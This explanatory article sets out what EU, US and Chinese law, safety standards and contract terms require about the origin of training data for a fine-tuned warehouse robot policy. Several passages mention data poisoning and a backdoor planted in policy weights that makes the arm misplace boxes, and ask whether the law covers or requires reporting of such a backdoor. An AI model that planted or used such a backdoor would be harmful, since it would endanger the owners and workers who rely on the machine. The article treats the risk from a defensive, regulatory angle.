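Article 53 also requires providers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, including the type and origin of the training data. This information would help an integrator more than the public summary does. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open models may be exempt from this obligation. An integrator that downloads an open backbone may therefore have no right to anything beyond the summary.

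### High-risk duties and the rules for machinery

The AI Act's strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their providers to manage training data properly, including documenting its origin and how they collected it. The technical documentation must describe the datasets, their origin, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, protection against data poisoning and tampered pretrained components. With these documents, an auditor would be able to make a good start on answering the warehouse's questions about lineage and contents.

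In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that delays the duties for high-risk AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the recitals, the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

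The Omnibus also treats machinery separately. Under the original act, a machine with AI in a safety role could have been subject to two sets of rules at once, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments move machinery to a part of the act where few of its articles apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the act's rules on data, documentation, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

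The list of rules to carry over omits Article 25. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A robot manufacturer could therefore have to document where its training data came from while the policy's developer has no matching duty to help. Even where Article 25 applies, it exempts people who publish components under an open licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. SmolVLA's developers would probably qualify for that exemption.

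The warehouse arm may not be high-risk. Under Article 6, AI in a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and keeps it behind a barrier, the integrator can argue that a policy failure would not endanger anyone.

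That rule makes sense for preventing injuries, but it means the data rules may not cover a backdoor that makes a robot put boxes in the wrong bin.

The act's high-risk duties still apply directly to medical devices, including surgical robots. A manufacturer that built a surgical robot on the surgical version of GR00T would need data documentation and a written agreement with its suppliers from 2 August 2028. However, the Commission may limit duties that medical-device law already covers equally well, and a design first sold before that date can stay on sale under the old rules unless it changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether a new set of weights is a significant change.

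### Software records, vulnerabilities and liability

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It binds the manufacturer of the finished machine, which can be an integrator that combines an arm, a gripper and software into a working machine. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

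One example is a trained network that detects people and stops the arm. The policy that moves the boxes usually performs no safety function, so it wouldn't trigger this assessment. It's also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights were frozen before delivery.

The software records required by the regulation are more useful for identifying a machine's software than for finding out what it was trained on. A machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to that software. It must also log each new version of its safety software and keep that record available for five years after the upload. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions and keep it available for a year. These logs are meant to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the owner has no general right to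 read them.

If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must, where appropriate, describe the data and the development and testing processes. This is the current requirement in the regulation that comes closest to covering training data, but it doesn't require dataset names or hashes. The manufacturer can keep the file private unless an authority makes a reasoned request.

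The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It can also cover the integrator's server if the arm needs that server to work. From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of at least the top-level software components, and can choose whether to show it to customers.

LeRobot would belong on that list. The SmolVLA checkpoint might not, because the act defines software as computer code, and a weights file contains numbers that code reads. The requirement does not appear to oblige the manufacturer to list the 481 datasets.

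The act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. If an integrator learns that attackers are exploiting the LeRobot flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must also tell affected users, including the warehouse owner. The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that an actively exploited backdoor in the weights could also have to be reported, but only once someone recognised the dropped boxes as an attack.

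After an accident, an injured person may be able to get more evidence than any of these laws gives a buyer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A worker hurt by the warehouse arm could seek the training logs this way. The warehouse company couldn't use the directive to recover its own business losses.

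### California and foreign-made robots

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have made available to Californians since January 2022. The summary includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and whether the developer cleaned the data or used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold, and it counts fine-tuning as a modification that can require a new summary.

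The law's definition of generative AI is hard to apply to robot policies. It covers AI that can generate "derived synthetic content, such as text, images, video, and audio" that resembles its training data. Few people would call a series of joint targets content, although a policy does imitate the demonstrations it learned from, and the words "such as" leave the list open. The law also covers only systems for public use, which may exclude an arm adapted for one warehouse. A publicly offered backbone that generates text fits the definition much better.

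American rules on foreign technology mostly concern the company that made a product. The American Security Drone Act, for example, restricts federal purchases of drones from certain foreign manufacturers, and members of Congress have proposed similar limits for Chinese robots. A Commerce Department rule on connected cars also covers software. Starting with model year 2027, it bars the sale of cars with certain software linked to China or Russia, but it doesn't apply to warehouse robot arms.

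Even a version for robots might not help an auditor much. An American company can build a policy on a Chinese backbone, and a Chinese company can train one entirely on American university datasets. Buyers who care about the origin of the data would need to know the model's lineage as well as the supplier's nationality.

### Chinese rules and robot safety standards

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require anyone providing a service to the public to use training data from lawful sources. During an inspection, providers must explain the origin, size and types of their training data and how they labelled it. The measures apply to services that generate content such as text, images, audio and video, so they could cover a robot's conversations with customers but probably not the policy that moves its arms. A national standard for generative services, in force since November 2025, gives more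 detailed checks for training data.

China has so far relied more on standards than on binding data rules for embodied AI, which includes robots. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI that covers data. The framework is a plan for technical standards and doesn't require developers to publish a list of their datasets.

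The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety and gives more detail on how reliable safety functions must be. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. The standard has no requirements for the training data of learned policies, so an integrator could meet it with a policy of unknown origin as long as the guards, force limits and stopping functions work.

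Standards committees are also drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance actively, including many humanoids. The main problem it addresses is that these robots can fall over when they lose power, so the usual emergency stop may be dangerous. Training data matters if a learned policy keeps the robot upright, but the robot can pass a safety test of its balance function without anyone disclosing who supplied the data.

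### Objections about cost and secrecy

The European Parliament and Council partly accept the industry's complaint about cost. In the Omnibus, they acknowledge that delays in standards and national oversight have made compliance a heavier burden than they expected, and they let smaller companies use simplified documentation. The complaint is weak, however, when an integrator has only fifty episodes to describe.

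The stronger objection is that the integrator can't describe data it never had access to. If a customer or a law demanded a complete history, the integrator might switch from SmolVLA to a model from a large supplier whose legal department could produce the right forms. The owner would then have better paperwork but less access to the data. To avoid this, a rule could accept a public list of datasets and their exact versions as documentation, whoever compiled it.

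The European Commission requires providers to identify large public datasets, which outsiders could already inspect, but for commercially licensed data they need only state that they have licences and what kinds of content those licences cover. This protects trade secrets well, but it gives outsiders the least detail about data for which they depend entirely on the developer.

Some companies object even to publishing general summaries of their training data. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak.

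Confidential access for regulators resolves most of the secrecy objection if regulators use it. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter offices, copy records and order access to AI systems when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Those powers don't cover systems related to machinery, so national authorities would have to examine the warehouse arm. They are unlikely to request the file on a single arm unless somebody has been hurt.

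### What the warehouse can demand by contract

A contract can name the exact files and give the owner a right to see them. Buyers can start from the updated model clauses for buying AI that a group of public-procurement specialists, supported by the Commission, published in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers data governance, technical documentation and audits, and private companies can borrow from it too. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 guidance advises federal agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a product.

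Notice of changes is probably the easiest term to get. The integrator would state the hash of the installed policy and the exact version of its base checkpoint, and promise not to replace either without written notice, a new hash and a short retest. If the policy runs on the integrator's server, the owner can't check which version is running and has to rely on this promise, so the contract should also require a log of every version that controlled the arm.

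A warranty on data needs more careful wording. The integrator controlled the fine-tuning, so it can reasonably promise that it used only the fifty listed episodes. For the earlier stages, it can't honestly promise that all the web images used to train the backbone were harmless, but it could promise that it downloaded the checkpoint from the official repository, checked any available signature, and passed on everything it knew about the data.

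If the promise is false, the warranty shifts some of the loss to the integrator, but often not all of it. Suppose the arm cost €40,000, the contract caps the integrator's liability at that price, and a planted backdoor causes €400,000 of damage. The owner would recover at most a tenth of the loss. A small integrator might not be able to pay more even without a cap, so the owner should ask whether the integrator's insurance covers faults in the robot policy.

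For an audit right to be useful, the contract must also require the integrator to keep the records. It should name the training script, logs, random seeds, frame order and intermediate checkpoints, and the parties should sign it before training begins. Otherwise the integrator may delete the records to free disk space before an accident leads to an audit. The integrator will reasonably want limits, such as an auditor bound to secrecy, a rule on who pays, and no more than one audit a year unless there has been an accident.

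*Escrow* protects against the integrator going out of business. A neutral third party keeps a copy of the records and releases it under agreed conditions, such as bankruptcy or a refusal to cooperate after an injury. The storage is cheap. At four bytes per weight, a SmolVLA policy takes up

$$450{,}000{,}000 \times 4 = 1.8 \text{ gigabytes},$$

and fifty short episodes add little. The escrow holder should compare the hash of the deposited policy with the one on the arm, because a sealed copy of the wrong file would be useless.

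None of these terms binds the people who trained the base checkpoint. SmolVLA is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the files "as is" and disclaims warranties. The integrator paid nothing for it and can't demand an audit. A company that sells a closed policy could offer warranties and access, but it has little reason to negotiate with the buyer of one robot arm. A group of warehouses buying several hundred together would have a better chance of getting them.
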